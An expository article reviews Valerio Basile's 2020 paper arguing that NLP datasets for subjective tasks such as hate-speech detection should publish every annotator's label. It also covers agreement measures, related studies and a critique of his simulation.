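# Valerio Basile's "It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It" (2020)

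## How a gold standard is made, and where the paper came from

Valerio Basile's *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It* (2020) is a ten-page position paper about the human-labelled data on which researchers train and test language software. Basile, a computational linguist at the University of Turin, wants researchers to publish every label from every annotator (a person who labels examples for such a dataset). Researchers usually merge those labels into one "correct" answer and publish only that. For tasks that depend on opinion, such as spotting hate speech or irony, he also wants researchers to test systems against the individual labels.

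### From many labels to one

Much of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, relies on supervised learning. A program receives examples with the right answers and adjusts itself until it can predict the answers for new examples. People supply most of the right answers.

A labelling project starts with a set of items, which may be words, sentences, tweets or whole documents. The researchers write guidelines that describe what to look for, usually with examples, and fix the list of permitted answers. Then they find annotators. Some projects use experts. Basile points out that this term can cover people who have been targets of hate speech, or activists, and very often it means the researchers, their students and their friends. Other projects hire crowd workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. This gets them many labels for little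 money, but the researchers know less about who the annotators are. It also leaves many labels missing, because each crowd worker labels only a share of the items, which may be large or tiny, whereas experts generally label every item.

Aggregation then turns the several labels for each item into one. The simplest method is majority vote, which keeps the label most annotators chose. Projects need an extra rule for ties, and they may average answers given on a numerical scale. Some projects also harmonize the contested items, which means that the annotators discuss them or go back to the guidelines, or an additional person judges them independently. The finished dataset, with one label per item, is called the gold standard, a term from monetary history, and from then on everybody treats its labels as the truth.

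Suppose three of five annotators call a tweet hateful and two do not. Under majority vote, the published dataset will label the tweet "hateful", just as it would a tweet that all five called hateful. In training, both tweets count equally as examples of hateful text. In testing, a program that labels the first tweet "not hateful" is marked wrong, just as it would be for the second, although two of the five annotators chose that label. Later users of the dataset cannot recover the split unless the project kept and shared the individual labels. Harmonization can remove the split even earlier, if the two dissenters give way in discussion and the project overwrites their original labels.

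Being outvoted on one tweet hardly matters, but if the same two people are repeatedly outvoted on the same sort of tweet, the data keeps no record of their consistent way of reading it.

This was the normal way to work for a long time. The organizers' message in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to Disagreement in NLP* (2024) describes resolving disagreement into a single truth as the field's dominant paradigm "until recently".

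### What agreement scores measure

Researchers do look at disagreement before they get rid of it. They compute inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how far the annotators gave the same labels. The crudest version is the percentage of items on which they match, and its weakness is that people can match by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for two annotators, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

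κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Take two annotators, A and B, who each label the same 100 tweets.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not hateful** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 tweets, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had still labeled 20 percent of the tweets "hateful" but chosen them at random, both would say "hateful" on about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the tweets and "not hateful" on about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means their agreement is a bit more than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

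A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means that the two annotators disagree systematically. The result depends heavily on how common each label is. If A and B had each used "hateful" for half of the tweets and still matched on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced data. Researchers judge by convention whether a score is high enough. Many use a scale that describes ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", but, as James notes, the field has never fully accepted its thresholds.

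Researchers read a low agreement score as a sign that the task is hard, because if every item has a right answer and competent people still disagree, either the items are difficult or the guidelines are unclear. In many projects, all the annotators label a small shared sample, and if their agreement passes some threshold, they divide up the rest and work alone. Lora Aroyo of VU University Amsterdam and Chris Welty of Google Research wrote in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article on the habits of annotation projects, that the vast majority of items, often more than 90 percent, are seen by only one person. Publishing the individual labels of such a dataset would help little, since most items have only one.

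The second common reading treats agreement as a ceiling on machine performance. If two people match on only 80 percent of the tweets, it seems odd to expect a program to do better. Basile says more cautiously that people take agreement as "related to the upper bound" of what a computer can score. His caution is sensible, and James passes on a warning from other researchers against treating agreement as a hard limit. For example, if five annotators each label 80 percent of items correctly on a yes-or-no task, and their mistakes are independent, any two of them will agree on 68 percent of the items (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong). But the majority of the five will be right on about 94 percent. A program that always gave the right answer would therefore match the gold standard about 94 percent of the time, far above the supposed ceiling of 68.

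All of this assumes that there is a right answer and that anyone who gives a different one has made a mistake. The table above neither supports nor contradicts that assumption. A and B labeled twenty tweets differently, and the count would be the same whether one of them was tired and clicked the wrong button or the two sincerely disagreed about what is hateful.

### Two versions and a confusing word

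Basile's paper exists in two versions. The first, subtitled "On the Impact of Pre-aggregation on the Evaluation of Highly Subjective Tasks", comes from a workshop for discussion papers at the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence's 2020 conference, held online on 27 November. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it at pages 31–40 of volume 2776 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings.

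The longer version, *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It* (Basile 2021, pages 441–453), came out the following year as a chapter in a Springer volume. Most of the text is the same as in the workshop paper, including the three numbered propositions and a simulation with invented annotators. The chapter adds an experiment on real tweets and a new subtitle that refers to better "evaluation and explanation" of subjective tasks.

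The chapter also replaces the workshop paper's term "pre-aggregated" with the clearer "non-aggregated". Basile uses "pre-aggregated" for the data he wants people to publish, meaning data that has not yet been aggregated, or "every single annotation". Most readers will take it to mean aggregated in advance, just as "pre-cooked" means cooked in advance. They would then misread one of his propositions, that researchers should test systems for highly subjective tasks against "pre-aggregated benchmarks", as support for the practice he is attacking.

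### Earlier objections to the single label

The complaint was at least five years old by 2020. Aroyo and Welty had listed seven "myths" of human annotation, and the first two were that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement between annotators is bad. They reached this view by working with medical texts, a less obviously subjective field than hate speech. One of their sentences mentions a class of drugs and a disease found in kidney patients who received them. Some annotators said the sentence expressed a cause, and others said a side effect. The two relations have different formal definitions, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which applied. More detailed guidelines would have forced the annotators to agree, but Aroyo and Welty thought this would only inflate the agreement score.

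Their alternative, "crowd truth", keeps the count of each label. They treat the labels on a sentence as a vector, with one dimension for each possible answer, and score each answer by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the answer's axis. The tweet with the 3–2 split would have the vector (3, 2), with length √13, so "hateful" would score 3/√13 ≈ 0.83 and "not hateful" 2/√13 ≈ 0.55. A unanimous tweet would score 1 and 0. They give sentences with split labels less weight in both training and testing, because they think a machine should not be penalized much for getting wrong what people find unclear. Basile, by contrast, holds that when the disagreement comes from differing opinions, each opinion should count equally.

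The toxicity of online comments is much closer to Basile's own subject, and a group at Delft University of Technology and IBM made several of his points first. In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) worked with 159,686 Wikipedia comments, each with ten labels, from 4,301 annotators. After they removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09 percent of the annotators agreed with the majority every time. That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the average annotator labelled some 370 comments and a single disagreement was enough to rule someone out. It does show that the majority is hardly ever a fixed group of people, since almost everyone is sometimes outside it.

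They also tested their classifiers on individual labels, much as Basile would later propose. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.76 against majority labels and 0.70 against individual ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a program that gives one answer per comment can match at most three of the five labels when annotators split 3–2. Training on individual labels raised the two scores only to 0.77 and 0.71. Adding each annotator's age, gender and education to the model's input, so that it could give different answers for different annotators, did not improve the average. But when Balayn and colleagues sorted the annotators by how often they disagreed with the majority, they found that accuracy had risen for those who disagreed most.

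A year later, two members of the group turned to the design of the test data. In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) treated bias as the exclusion of opinions and called a system biased if it works better for some of its users than for others. They listed what a project should decide before it collects labels, including which traits of the annotators matter and how many people of each kind it needs. The Wikipedia toxicity data fell short of this standard, with only 30 annotators over 60 and 1,862 aged 18 to 30. Balayn and Bozzon ask for more than Basile does. He asks projects to release the labels they have, but even a full release of the Wikipedia labels would show almost nothing about how people over 60 read the comments.

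Basile cites Aroyo and Welty, but neither of the Delft papers is in his reference list. He names *Harmonization Sometimes Harms* (Klenner, Göhring and Amsler 2020), which appeared in June 2020, five months before the workshop, as perhaps the closest work to his own position. Klenner and his colleagues use sentiment inference to argue that harmonization is not always the best way to make a gold standard. In their view, majority vote does not find the true centre of the annotators' judgments, and even the true centre would be a poor training target for a system meant to reproduce readers' typical reactions. Basile describes their remedy as a weighting scheme built on the individual labels. He presents a 2020 paper he wrote with Sohail Akhtar and Viviana Patti as a stronger version of the same idea, in which every perspective found among the annotators gets equal weight.

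Basile's position paper has less data behind it than the Delft work by Balayn and her colleagues, but his proposal is broader. They were trying to fix one kind of classifier, while Basile addresses his call for individual labels to "every NLP researcher and developer of language resources", whatever their task.

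## Why one correct label fails for matters of opinion

Basile distinguishes objective tasks, where a judgment depends only on the text, from subjective tasks, where it also depends on the annotator. Annotators' labels should agree on an objective task, apart from a little noise, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on a subjective one. He treats the distinction as a scale, with part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on) near the objective end and labeling offensive language near the other. He attributes differences between taggers' answers to mistakes and different readings of the rules, not to "actual, heartfelt disagreement". But people sincerely differ over what offends them, and he argues that in such cases all the annotators' opinions are correct.

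He does not set the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Judgments of offensive language depend partly on the person who makes them.
2. Two competent annotators can therefore label the same text differently without either making a mistake.
3. When that happens, both labels are correct.
4. Aggregation assumes that every item has exactly one correct label.
5. On a subjective task, aggregation therefore rests on a false assumption.

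The claim that both labels are correct makes sense for offence. If one annotator reports that a tweet offends her and another reports that it does not offend him, each is describing their own reaction, so both can be right. The claim is harder to defend for hate speech, because "this is hate speech" and "this is not hate speech" seem to contradict each other. One can still hold that no fact settles the matter, but this would mean only that neither annotator is wrong, not that both are right. Basile illustrates his claim with offensive language and supports it with studies of hate speech, but he does not discuss this difference. The difference does not undermine his argument against aggregating labels, which requires only that neither label is a mistake.

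If Basile is right, agreement scores are also less meaningful for subjective tasks, because a single number mixes annotators' mistakes with their differences of opinion.

### Three propositions

Basile draws three numbered conclusions, here in plain words:

- **Proposition 1:** labels that differ because opinions differ should count equally in the making of a gold standard.
- **Proposition 2:** projects should always publish human-labelled data with every individual label.
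- **Proposition 3:** researchers should test systems for highly subjective tasks against individual labels.

Basile mentions only "two recommendations" in his closing section. These are presumably the calls to publish and to test, with equal counting as the principle behind them.

Equal counting is the most demanding of the three because it depends on both the claim that all the opinions are correct and the claim that correct opinions deserve equal weight. Basile gives no separate argument for the second claim.

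The call to publish individual annotators' labels requires only that merging them destroys information somebody could use, which it does even if every tweet has one right label. A researcher who believes in single labels would still want the individual ones, to catch careless annotators or to replace majority vote with something better. One can therefore accept the call to publish and reject the claim that matters of opinion have no single correct label.

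Basile gives a practical reason for testing against individual labels. A system may have learned several perspectives, but if the test set has one label per item, it must still reduce its output to one label to be scored. Such testing requires that more than one answer be legitimate, but not that all answers get equal weight, since a tester could give more weight to the people whom the tweets attack.

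### Evidence from hateful tweets

Basile's main evidence comes from his own work with Sohail Akhtar and Viviana Patti. In 2019 they introduced a polarization index, which separates a clash between two camps from scattered disagreement. Akhtar (2021), in *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, his doctoral thesis, describes it in detail. The method divides the annotators into k groups and computes an agreement score, a, for each group and for everyone together. The score is a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the labels are from an even split, divided by the number of labels. With two possible labels, this equals the squared difference between their shares, so unanimity scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The polarization of an item is then:

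P = (1/k) × [sum over the groups of a(group) × (1 − a(everyone))]

(The thesis prints an extra "1 −" in the definition of a, which contradicts its own worked examples. The version here fits them.)

For the tweet that three of five annotators call hateful, the label shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so overall agreement is (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. If the three form one group and the two dissenters the other, each group is unanimous and the polarization index is P = ½ × (0.96 + 0.96) = 0.96. If instead the group of three splits 2–1 and the group of two splits 1–1, their agreement scores are about 0.11 and 0, and P drops to about 0.05. Majority vote labels the tweet hateful in both cases.

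A pilot tested whether the index detects real differences between people. Three migrants and students of Muslim background and three researchers of Western background labelled 119 tweets about Brexit. Agreement on hate speech, measured by kappa, was 0.54 within each group but 0.35 across all six. Splitting the six by background gave an average polarization of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for the nine other ways to split them into threes. Random errors would not follow background like this, so the pilot supports Basile's premise that labels depend on the judge. But it involved only six people, and the Western group also had experience in annotation, which may explain part of the gap.

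Most datasets do not record who the annotators were. For those, Akhtar and his colleagues tried every way of dividing the annotators into two groups and kept the division with the highest average polarization. They used 6,361 English tweets, treated as separate datasets for sexism and racism, and 1,859 Italian tweets labelled for homophobia. The groups they found are not very convincing as camps, because even in the most polarized division they were, on average, barely more united than the annotators as a whole. On racism, kappa was 0.23 overall and 0.22 and 0.25 within the groups; on sexism, it was 0.58 overall and 0.53 and 0.64 within them.

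The 2019 experiment then used the index to change the training data, deleting the most polarized tweets and adding extra copies of the less polarized ones. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged), rose from 0.787 to 0.798 on sexism, from 0.184 to 0.297 on racism and from 0.190 to 0.337 on homophobia. Most of the gain came from the copies, since deletion alone raised the racism score only to 0.199.

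This is strange support for the paper's position that diverging opinions should count equally. The deleted tweets are the ones on which two groups each agree internally but contradict each other. The reason for deleting them, which Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) restate in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, is that they confuse the classifier. This is close to the old view of disagreement as noise. The experiment does support the call to publish individual labels, because computing the index requires them.

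The next study fits Basile's position better. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, took a majority vote within each group and trained a separate model on each set of labels, using versions of the language model BERT. They then combined the two models into an "inclusive" classifier, which flags a tweet if either model does. The F1 scores for the hateful class were:

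| Dataset | Hateful tweets | Trained on everyone's majority | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 810 of 6,361 | 0.756 | 0.752 | **0.802** | 0.778 |
| Racism | 100 of 6,361 | 0.312 | 0.488 | 0.419 | **0.542** |
| Homophobia | 224 of 1,859 | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.262 | **0.367** |

Basile writes that the inclusive classifier "proved to work better than all the others". It beat the ordinary model on all three datasets, but the second group's model alone did better on sexism. The gains come from recall, which rose from 0.194 to 0.612 on racism, while precision fell from 0.852 to 0.532. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, the inclusive classifier is bound to find more because it flags whatever either group's model flags. The racism scores are also unreliable, because a test set with a fifth of the data would contain only about 20 racist tweets.

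The inclusive classifier does not weigh opinions equally, either. When the groups disagree, it always uses the label from the group that sees hate. That may be a sensible policy for a hate-speech filter, but it differs from Basile's. All the models were also tested on the same fixed set, with one label per tweet. Basile says this kind of test is unfair to systems that learn several perspectives.

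### Whose labels the majority loses

An independent study gives firmer support to the call to publish annotator-level labels. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority on the items they had labelled, across eight yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, the majority represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, and for sentiment about a third of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. Agreement was this low even though each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which pushes agreement up.

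Some of these people were surely careless, so the researchers also looked for social patterns in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators 0.37. This gap was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group, so race is a weak predictor of whether the majority will outvote a particular person. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

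Prabhakaran and colleagues ask projects to release individual labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide "whether and how to utilize or aggregate" them. This request includes the second proposition but not the first. They say it isn't enough to publish the percentage of annotators who chose each label, as some projects do, because percentages show which tweets divided people but not whether the same people dissented every time. They would also like projects to share details of annotators' backgrounds where this can be done responsibly.

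Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, criticize assumptions on both sides of this debate. Defenders of the single label often call an annotator "biased" because her labels are far from the average, which confuses a statistical fact with prejudice. An annotator from the community under attack may differ from the average because she knows more about the context. Researchers who want to keep disagreement often assume that demographics explain it. In one hate-speech study that Fleisig and colleagues describe, race helped to predict people's labels, but gender and education did not. Social media use and views about whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal. These results are a reason to doubt that Akhtar and his colleagues' automatic groups reflect ethnicity, culture and social background, as the researchers had hoped.

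### Are all the opinions correct?

Whether a task is subjective depends partly on what researchers ask annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which surveys annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief written into the guidelines. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, because annotators should apply the policy whether or not they like it.

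Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

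This is a problem for Basile's scale, because the tweets were the same and only the instructions changed. Counting labels equally makes no sense when they are prescriptive, since an annotator who departs from the policy has misapplied it. Guidelines only move the opinion from the annotators to whoever writes the rules, and Röttger and colleagues accept that the choice of rule can shut out minority beliefs. But counting labels equally does not help decide who should write the rules. The result with the short definition is more favorable to Basile, because it suggests that projects with thin guidelines collect personal opinions whether they mean to or not, and that his diagnosis applies to their data.

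Another worry is moral: treating hate as a matter of opinion may make it easier to excuse. The five volunteers who labelled the Italian homophobia data differed, by design, in their personal views on LGBT issues. Suppose one of them is hostile and marks an abusive tweet as harmless. Counting all labels equally would give that label the same weight as a gay annotator's. Basile could answer that majority vote is worse, since it discards the gay annotator's label whenever the hostile view is more common. But equal counting gives no reason to prefer the gay annotator's label either. Fleisig and colleagues object to averaging because people are not equally well informed or equally affected by a model's decisions, and the same objection applies to equal weights. Akhtar proposes that, where annotators' backgrounds are known, a system could prefer the model trained on labels from a group that includes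 the victims. This is a reasonable answer to the worry, but it means no longer giving every annotator's view equal weight.

A more technical difficulty is that much disagreement has nothing to do with opinion. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), reports a 2025 finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. If answers vary that much by chance, two people with identical views would also differ on about a quarter of the items. Annotators in the group that Röttger and colleagues asked for personal feelings differed from one another on 26 percent of the tweets. The tasks are not the same, so this does not prove that those annotators held the same views, but much of what looks like a difference of opinion could be noise.

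Basile's first proposition covers only labels that differ because of "diverging opinions", which excludes mistakes. But his paper offers no way to tell whether a given label is a mistake or an opinion. Researchers can partly separate the two by including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or by checking how long annotators took. The polarization index also helps, at least when the annotators divide into real groups.

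The label scheme can also cause disagreement. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which experts sorted sentences from commercial documents into categories of persuasive value. They split the categories into nine yes-or-no questions and found that nearly half of the sentences with any persuasive value fitted more than one category. Annotators who had to choose just one were likely to disagree even when their opinions were similar. A project with this problem needs to fix its categories before it counts labels, whether or not it gives them equal weight.

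One alternative is to clean the data. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, want test examples to have reliably correct labels. They write about general language understanding, not hate speech, but they too recognize that people can legitimately disagree, for example about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators say yes. Such cases are common even in tasks that look objective, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found 20 percent of examples significantly ambiguous across several datasets for that task.

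Bowman and Dahl's remedy is to remove erroneous examples and "properly handle" ambiguous ones. Removing errors is compatible with everything Basile proposes, but removing every contested example would not be, since a hate-speech test without the contested tweets would cover only the easy ones. Bowman and Dahl also give a reason to distrust single-label tests that Basile could have used. When people legitimately disagree, a program can learn to predict the most common answer, while each human annotator reports his or her own judgment. The program may then outscore every individual person and look superhuman only because it predicts the most common answer well.

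## The simulation of difficulty and subjectivity

With real labels, nobody can say for certain which disagreements are mistakes and which are opinions, so Basile wrote a simulation in which he controls the amount of each. He presents it as a way to "exemplify the main arguments" without the noise of real data, not as proof that any method works in practice.

### The setup

Ten simulated annotators, in two groups of five that stand for different backgrounds, each label 1,000 items as 0 or 1. Difficulty is the chance that an annotator gives the wrong label. Subjectivity is the chance that an item is a matter of opinion, in which case the label depends on the annotator's group. Annotators can make mistakes on these items too.

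Each item also has 100 binary features, which are the classifier's only input. Basile generates them so that they correlate with the annotations, then adds 20 percent random noise. When difficulty and subjectivity are both zero, he expects the classifier to be about 80 percent accurate.

Both settings run from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, and Basile generates ten datasets for each of the 25 combinations. The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of ten nodes and one output node. He tests it by 10-fold cross-validation, splitting the items into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. This gives one accuracy figure per dataset. He reports that changing the network's size and other settings did not significantly affect his conclusions.

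Basile evaluates classifiers on the data in two ways. In the first, he merges the ten labels for each item by majority vote, then trains and tests one classifier on the merged labels. In the second, he trains and tests a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and averages the ten accuracies.

### What Basile found

With majority labels, accuracy falls as difficulty rises, as expected, but this link weakens as subjectivity rises. Basile takes this to suggest that difficulty and subjectivity are different phenomena, and that standard testing measures both at once. With individual labels, the link between difficulty and accuracy is "much clearer", and the results vary less across the ten runs. He sees this as evidence that all the annotators' opinions matter, "not only in principle" but also for testing classifiers fairly.

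Basile shows these results as plots, without correlation coefficients, averages or any measure of scatter. In the abstract, he claims more than the plots show when he writes of a "lack of correlation" between difficulty, subjectivity and the quality of the classifier's predictions. He kept the phrase in the abstract of the longer version. In the body of the paper, he says only that the negative correlation between difficulty and accuracy gets weaker.

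Difficulty and subjectivity are uncorrelated in the simulation only because Basile paired every value of one with every value of the other. The simulation therefore cannot show that they are different phenomena, since he made them different when he wrote the program. He can use it to test whether a single accuracy figure conflates them, and whether averaging over annotators helps to separate them.

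A later summary in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes difficulty as the "general ambiguity" of the task. This is loose, since an ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading, while the simulated annotators are simply wrong. It also credits the second scoring method with "a more stable evaluation", which fairly describes the narrower band but does not explain why the band is narrower.

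### How voting treats mistakes and opinions

Some arithmetic that is not in Basile's paper shows why majority labels would produce the pattern he reports. It assumes that the two groups give opposite labels on subjective items and that a coin toss settles ties.

Take a subjective item first. If nobody makes a mistake, five annotators say 1 and five say 0, so the vote is tied every time. At difficulty 0.1, the vote is tied only when both groups make the same number of mistakes:

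P(tie) = 0.590² + 0.328² + 0.073² + … ≈ 0.46

The terms are the chances of zero, one and two mistakes in a group of five, each squared because both groups must make the same number of mistakes. The two groups win the other 54 percent of votes equally often. The gold label on a subjective item is therefore as random as a coin toss at every level of difficulty, so no classifier can learn to predict it.

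On an objective item, all ten annotators are trying to give the same answer, and voting removes most of their mistakes.

| Difficulty (each annotator's error rate) | Wrong majority labels on objective items | Tied votes on subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 25% |

Voting works well at an error rate of 20 percent but badly at 40 percent. Accuracy against majority labels should therefore barely change at first and then drop steeply as the error rate rises.

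To turn this into rough accuracy scores, suppose that the classifier finds the right answer to 80 percent of the objective items, that its errors have nothing to do with the annotators' mistakes, and that it can only guess on subjective items. (A real network would do somewhat worse, because mistakes in the training labels would mislead it.) Its expected scores are:

| Difficulty | Majority labels, subjectivity 0 | Majority labels, subjectivity 0.4 | Individual labels, subjectivity 0 | Individual labels, subjectivity 0.4 |
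|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 67% | 68% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 58% | 56% | 54% |

With majority labels, raising difficulty from its lowest level to its highest lowers the score by 16 points when no items are subjective, but by only about 10 when 40 percent of them are. Difficulty has less effect when more items are subjective because it can only lower the score on objective items; the score on subjective items is already at 50 percent. This matches Basile's first finding, and his interpretation is right, since a score of 68 percent against majority labels could come from a fairly difficult objective task or an easy subjective one.

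### Why individual labels might look clearer

Basile's second finding is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible causes, only one of which involves opinions.

Averaging alone would give the second method a narrower band. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80 percent, its score on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. The mean of ten independent scores of this kind has a standard error of 0.4 points. Basile's ten scores are not independent, because all ten classifiers see the same items with the same features, so the true narrowing must be smaller. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.5, for example, the standard error of the mean would be 0.9 points.

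These figures are also approximate because the ten rounds of cross-validation reuse one dataset, so their scores are correlated, as *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) explains. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) warns that ignoring such correlations can lead researchers to underestimate the variance badly. Basile did not need to estimate the variance from the rounds, because he had ten fresh datasets for every setting and the standard deviation of their ten scores would have measured the scatter directly.

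Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend averaging scores over annotators partly because it lowers the variance. That is a good reason, but it would also hold if all the annotators' disagreements were mistakes rather than differences of opinion.

The second possible cause is that individual labels contain the mistakes that voting removes. The columns for subjectivity 0 show this. Raising difficulty from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score against individual labels by 6 points, but lowers the score against majority labels by less than a tenth of a point, which would be invisible in a plot. Difficulty and accuracy are thus more closely linked under individual labels even when no item is a matter of opinion. This doesn't clearly favor individual labels. If an item has a right answer, a classifier should get credit for finding it, and scoring against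 majority labels does this better.

The third possible cause, and the only one that involves perspectives, is that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels may learn the opinions of that annotator's group. Whether it can do so depends on the simulation's features, which the paper doesn't describe in enough detail. Basile says that the features correlate with "the annotations", but there are ten sets of annotations, and they conflict on subjective items.

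If half of the features followed one group and half followed the other, each classifier could learn to use the half that fits its annotator. It would then do as well on subjective items as on objective ones, so the scores for subjectivity 0.4 would be the same as those for subjectivity 0. The averaged score would depend on difficulty alone, as Basile wants.

Suppose that all the features followed the first group. Classifiers for that group would do well on subjective items, but those for the second group would give the first group's answer and usually be wrong. Accuracy on subjective items would average 50 percent across all ten classifiers, as in the last column of the table. Rising subjectivity would then weaken the link with difficulty by the same proportion under individual labels as under majority labels. The averaged score would not separate the two settings either, since it would be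 68 percent both for a task with difficulty 0.2 and no subjectivity and for one with subjectivity 0.4 and no difficulty. But the majority score would be 79 percent for the first task and 68 percent for the second, so a researcher with both scores could tell the tasks apart.

Basile does not describe how he adds noise to the 100 features. If each feature independently matched the right label 80 percent of the time, a classifier that counted them would almost never be wrong, so the expected accuracy of 80 percent suggests that the noise affects many features of an item at once. The features also can't simply be copied from the labels that the classifier is tested on, because the mistakes would be copied too, and accuracy would not fall as difficulty rose.

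Basile doesn't say how he breaks ties, which matters a great deal with ten annotators in two equal groups. If his program broke every tie in favor of 0, then at difficulty 0.1 about 73 percent of subjective items would have the gold label 0, and the classifier could score higher by guessing 0 more often. If it chose whichever tied label came first in the list, and the list began with the first group's labels, then at difficulty 0 the gold standard would be the first group's opinion.

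### Runs that would separate the explanations

Basile's simulation already includes a useful control, the setting where difficulty and subjectivity are both zero. All ten annotators then give identical labels, so the two scoring methods use exactly the same data. If the band is still narrower under the second method, the only possible reason is that he averaged over ten training runs. Basile does not discuss this comparison.

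A few more runs would settle most of the rest:

- Plot the ten annotators' scores separately, without averaging them. If the band becomes as wide as it is for majority labels, averaging had made it narrow.
- Keep the even splits on subjective items, but choose a new random five annotators to take each side every time. No annotator would then have a consistent point of view. If the link with difficulty stayed as clear as before, shared perspectives could not be the cause.
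- Train on majority labels and test on individual ones, and the other way round. Basile changes the training labels and the test labels together, so he can't tell which change made the difference. The Delft toxicity study had tried all four combinations two years earlier.
- Make the groups unequal.

The even split of annotators matters most for Basile's argument. He objects that majority vote silences minorities, but his simulation has no minority, since five annotators are on each side and each group wins about half of the subjective items. With seven against three, the larger group would win every subjective item at difficulty 0 and about 93 percent of them at difficulty 0.1. If the features reflected the larger group's opinions, a classifier could predict the gold labels accurately even though the other three annotators were repeatedly outvoted. Majority labels would then look better than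 they do in Basile's plots, although the harm he is worried about would be greater.

### Whether aggregation changes which system wins

Researchers mostly use test scores to choose between systems, so a scoring method that lowers every system's score by ten points does little damage compared with one that ranks the worse system first. Basile never compares two rival systems on the same data, so he does not show that aggregation changes which one scores higher.

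In Basile's simulation, scoring against the gold labels and scoring against every annotator's labels would usually rank two systems the same way, at least if a coin toss settles the ties. On a subjective item, any system that gives one answer will match half of the annotators, and it will match the gold label half of the time. The system that does better on objective items will therefore have the higher expected score under both methods, as long as its errors are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes.

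The result changes if one of the systems can give different answers for different groups. For example, with difficulty 0 and subjectivity 0.4, System X might give one answer per item and get 80 percent of the objective items right. System Y might get 75 percent of those right, but give each group its preferred answer on subjective items 80 percent of the time.

| | Majority labels | Individual labels |
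|---|---|---|
| System X | 68% | 68% |
| System Y | 65% | 77% |

Y easily gets the best score when tested against individual labels. Majority labels force it to give one answer, so its information about the two groups doesn't help. This situation led Basile to call for tests against individual labels, and he could have shown it in the simulation by adding a system like Y.

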